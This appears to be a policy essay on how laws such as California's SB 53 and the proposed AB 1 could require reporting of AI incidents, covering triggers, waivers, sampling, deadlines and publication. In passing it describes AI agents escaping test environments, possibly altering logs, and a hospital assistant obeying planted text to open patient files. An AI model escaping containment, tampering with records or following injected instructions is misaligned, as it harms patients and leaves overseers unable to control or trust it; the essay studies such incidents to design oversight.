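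OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare intrusion. It would probably not cover the visa applications or the false police tip, because the models didn't bypass any security controls. It would also exclude the theft of a developer's own model, since the developer isn't a third party. The word "could" broadens the proposal, because a failed break-in might count. American bank regulators dropped the same word from their rule after commenters called it speculative.

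On 18 November, Governor Newsom's administration recommended expanded incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to shut down dangerous models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

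A bill, AB 1, followed on 7 December. It would expand the definition of critical safety incidents to cover the summer's losses of control, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have 24 hours to report them, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill seems to add reportable events without reversing the burden of proof. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports the bill, expects it to pass in similar form once its sponsors fix some technical problems.

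### Which event starts the presumption

A narrow trigger, such as access to personal data, is easy to apply but would miss most of the 2026 laboratory incidents. A broad one, such as any failure of a safeguard, would cover them but also many trivial events. A legislature can use more than one trigger, requiring reports of the most serious events regardless of the evidence and applying a presumption to the rest.

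*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria to decide whether to escalate the incident, alert other countries, or discard it.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| AI causation | Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor? |
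| Scope | Do existing laws exclude the field, such as military use? |
| Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone copy out a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? |
| Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? |
| Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it? |
| Spread | Does containing it require several countries? |
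| Irreversibility | Could permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a failure that could occur elsewhere? |

The events in the third row require escalation even if nobody has confirmed harm. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox or SARS. Gomez and colleagues consider such a trigger justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. The theft of a frontier model could meet all three conditions. The developer would know about the theft but couldn't see what the thief did with the model, while a hospital treating the victims wouldn't know about the theft.

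Even this framework can leave the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm. Gomez and colleagues tested it on ten incidents, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the assessors discarded the case. If assessors test for causation before they consider gravity, uncertainty about the cause can keep a very serious case from being escalated. For grave events, a reasonable suspicion that AI contributed should be enough, as it is for deaths under the EU AI Act.

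A list of serious events goes out of date, but general wording lets companies dispute what they must report. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited unclear federal rules on which safety documents they had to submit. The manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problems investigators had identified. A short list that an agency can extend seems better than a general phrase like "serious AI event".

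### What evidence ends it

Companies would prefer a checklist, because they could tell in advance whether they qualified for a waiver. But a checklist can excuse incidents that should be reported. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, in a study by Aniket Kesari that Wei and Heim cite.

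HIPAA's four factors are harder to exploit in this way, but two honest companies can apply them and reach different answers. A law could keep the factors and also require the company to state how likely its search was to have found any misuse. Suppose a company puts the chance of theft at p before it searches, and the regulator wants a clean search to lower that to r. If the search raises no false alarms, its probability of detecting a theft must be at least (p − r) / (p(1 − r)).

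For example, bringing a 30% chance down to 5% requires a search that would detect about 88% of thefts. But if the company starts with an estimate of 10%, a search that detects only 53% is enough. Companies would have a reason to start with a low estimate. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing starting estimates for common kinds of incident, based on cases that investigators later resolved. At first, it would have few such cases to use.

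The company also needs to keep records where the AI system can't alter them. Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately document less. A presumption discourages this, but only for incidents that someone else might discover.

### Filed waivers and who reads them

Keeping a waiver on file takes a company little effort, and its engineers may write more candidly if they don't expect an official to read it. The disadvantage is that outsiders may never look at it. Sentara had to send its waivers to HHS for two years as a punishment, but a legislature could make this routine for AI developers.

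A waiver that a company has to file is partly just another report, so the filing should be short. It could give the date, the kind of event and the reason for the waiver in a few lines, while the company keeps the full assessment. The regulator would then know how many waivers each company had claimed, and could ask to see a random sample of the assessments.

Regulators can detect widespread problems by reading a sample of waivers. If 5% of a company's waivers are wrong and the regulator reads 60 of them, there is about a 95% chance that the sample will include at least one wrong one. Sampling is much less effective at deterring a single important lie. If the regulator reads a tenth of all waivers and has no other way to find out, a company has a 90% chance of getting away with a false one. When disclosure would cost $5 million, the penalty would have to be at least $45 million to make honesty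 cheaper. That is far above SB 53's cap, so the regulator needs to read every waiver for the more serious events.

The person who reads the waivers could be an official, an auditor or someone who works inside the laboratory. California has recently passed laws that create a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a registry of AI auditors. AB 1 would go further and have the state assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. An embedded evaluator could notice an incident that the company never assessed, and which would therefore never appear in a waiver. But evaluators who spend years beside the same engineers may come to share their judgement. Matias and Zhang (2026) call for strong standards on conflicts of interest in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, and the state could also rotate the evaluators.

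Who receives the reports also affects how frank they are. According to Wei and Heim, NASA's aviation reporting scheme succeeded largely because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. A copy of that scheme for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so an independent recipient isn't enough to make a voluntary system work. SB 53 partly separates reporting from enforcement, because the emergency office receives reports and the Attorney General seeks penalties. AB 1 would let the emergency office issue orders as well, which would make it more useful in a crisis but might make people less willing to admit mistakes to it.

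### When a short first report is due

A reporting deadline of a day or two lets officials act while an incident is still going on, but it also makes a presumption of harm much more demanding. Suppose a company has 100 incidents that will all turn out to be harmless, and it can show this for 20 of them within a day, 60 within 15 days and 90 within 60 days. If the rule presumes harm, the company must report 80 of them under a one-day deadline, 40 under a 15-day deadline and 10 under a 60-day deadline.

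A phased report avoids most of this conflict. The company first sends a few facts and says the harm is unknown, then adds its findings later. Wei and Heim think this may suit severe AI incidents, because officials can decide whether to respond while the company keeps investigating. The law should also let the company close the case if it later shows the risk was low. Without that option, a company that reported early would gain nothing from proving the incident was harmless.

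Even a short report takes attention away from the emergency. A one-hour deadline makes sense when lives are at risk, but a security team that has just found an intruder should spend its first hour removing the intruder.

### Which reports become public

Publication helps other companies learn from a failure and lets outsiders check whether the regulator acted, but it can also help attackers. Wei and Heim distinguish security vulnerabilities, which can be risky to share, from safety hazards, which others can learn from only if people share them. An escaped agent may involve both if it found a vulnerability in widely used software and ignored its instructions.

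California keeps the reports confidential. Its emergency office runs a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under the statutory text on Counsel Stack, officials who pass on a report must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

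A workable compromise would be to publish quarterly counts of reports and waivers, and a description of each confirmed serious incident once the company has fixed the fault. First reports would stay confidential, since many will be wrong. But if an agent has entered someone else's server, confidentiality shouldn't delay a warning to the owner.

### A combined rule

A rule that uses all three approaches might read as follows.

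1. **Always report.** An organisation must report within 24 hours if it reasonably suspects that someone has copied a frontier model's weights without permission, that an AI system has given real help with a weapon of mass destruction, that an AI agent has entered another organisation's systems without permission or instruction, or that an AI system has contributed to a death. It must also tell the owner of any system the agent entered.
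2. **Report unless the risk was low.** If someone gains unauthorised access to data through an AI system, or a safeguard meant to contain or monitor an AI system fails in use, the organisation must send a short report within 72 hours. It may waive or later close the report if preserved records show a low risk to data and people, and a low risk that the same failure will do harm next time. It must send the regulator a brief notice of each waiver and keep the assessment for five years.
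3. **Report only if harm occurs.** Any other fault requires a report within 15 days of the organisation learning that it has injured someone or caused significant loss. The organisation must count faults with the same cause together.

The list in the first part is close to the immediate-escalation events that Gomez and colleagues propose. The requirement to combine faults comes from their pattern criterion, which they based on EU financial rules. Those rules also show how to define a significant loss with numbers. Their measures of a major incident include whether it affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts longer than 24 hours or costs more than €100,000.

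The reference to "next time" matters when safeguards fail. A company may be able to prove that an escaped agent harmed nobody, but if that was only because the agent found nothing of value, the failure is still worth reporting.

### Three tests of the rule

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw like EchoLeak, tests it only on her own accounts and tells the vendor. Nobody has gained access to anyone's data, and no safeguard has failed in ordinary use, so the flaw falls under the third part and needs no report. But this exemption gives the vendor a reason not to check whether attackers used the flaw, so the law should require the vendor to search its logs as well as preserve them.

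The answer changes if the researcher reaches real data. Gomez and colleagues describe how researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, an AI agent platform, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The second part would apply, and the company could waive the report only if its records showed that nobody else had got in. If the database had been open for weeks without logs, the company would have to report.

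The second part also applies to the hospital assistant that obeyed planted text and opened 40 patient files. The hospital has no outbound logs, so it must send a short report within 72 hours. If the vendor produces complete logs ten weeks later and they show that no data left the hospital, the hospital can close its report to the AI regulator. But it can't take back the letters HIPAA will have required it to send patients by then, which is a good reason to allow regulators to be told sooner than patients.

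Finally, suppose an agent leaves its test environment but stays on the laboratory's own network, where a second barrier stops it from reaching the internet. A safeguard has failed, so the developer has to justify a waiver. It probably can if the agent couldn't edit the logs, the logs show every action it took, the second barrier would have stopped another attempt, and engineers have repaired the first barrier. If the agent could have changed the logs, the developer must report the incident. A laboratory with many such escapes could send its waiver notices monthly. A sudden rise in their number would itself be useful information.

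### The cost to small deployers

A small clinic that uses an AI scheduling tool might find it hard to justify any waiver, because its vendor holds most of the records. Sidhu and colleagues add that a deployer may not be able to monitor everything users give a system as context. But the clinic can always report instead of investigating, so a short form limits what the presumption can cost a small organisation. If the clinic has six incidents a year and the form takes half an hour, reporting them all would take three hours of staff time, or $180 at $60 an hour. Six proper risk assessments at four hours each would cost $1,440.

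The real cost would be higher if each report led to long questions from the regulator, or if the clinic had to send the same facts to several agencies. Wei and Heim note that 22 American federal agencies already have at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of which overlap. An AI regulator should accept a copy of a HIPAA notice in place of its own form. It could also let a vendor file one report for all the customers a fault affected, as NHTSA allows for vehicle crashes.

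Neither arrangement helps a clinic that runs a downloaded open-weight model. The model's developer can't observe what happens on the clinic's computers, and there may be no vendor to ask for logs. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting duties should therefore cover the whole supply chain, and that governments should provide infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

### Where it would still fail

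The rule can't produce a report of an incident that nobody notices. A duty to monitor would help, and is probably the most useful part of OpenAI's proposal, but an agent may find a route that the monitors don't watch. Companies could also make honest mistakes about which part of the rule applies. If a developer treated a failed safeguard as a minor fault, the regulator would receive neither a report nor a waiver notice.

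Some harms have no single event that could start a 72-hour reporting deadline. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, according to Gomez and colleagues. Combining such cases by cause would produce either one permanent incident or an endless series of reports. Gomez and colleagues suggest adapting a method from banks, which track their usual losses from fraud and escalate when losses pass a set limit. A developer would measure how often certain harms appear in its users' conversations and report an abnormal rise. Developers would have to agree on what to measure, which they haven't yet done.

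A national rule also depends on what other governments do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. If an agent escapes in California and enters a server in a country without such arrangements, the developer can tell the server's owner, but that country may have no office ready to warn anyone else.
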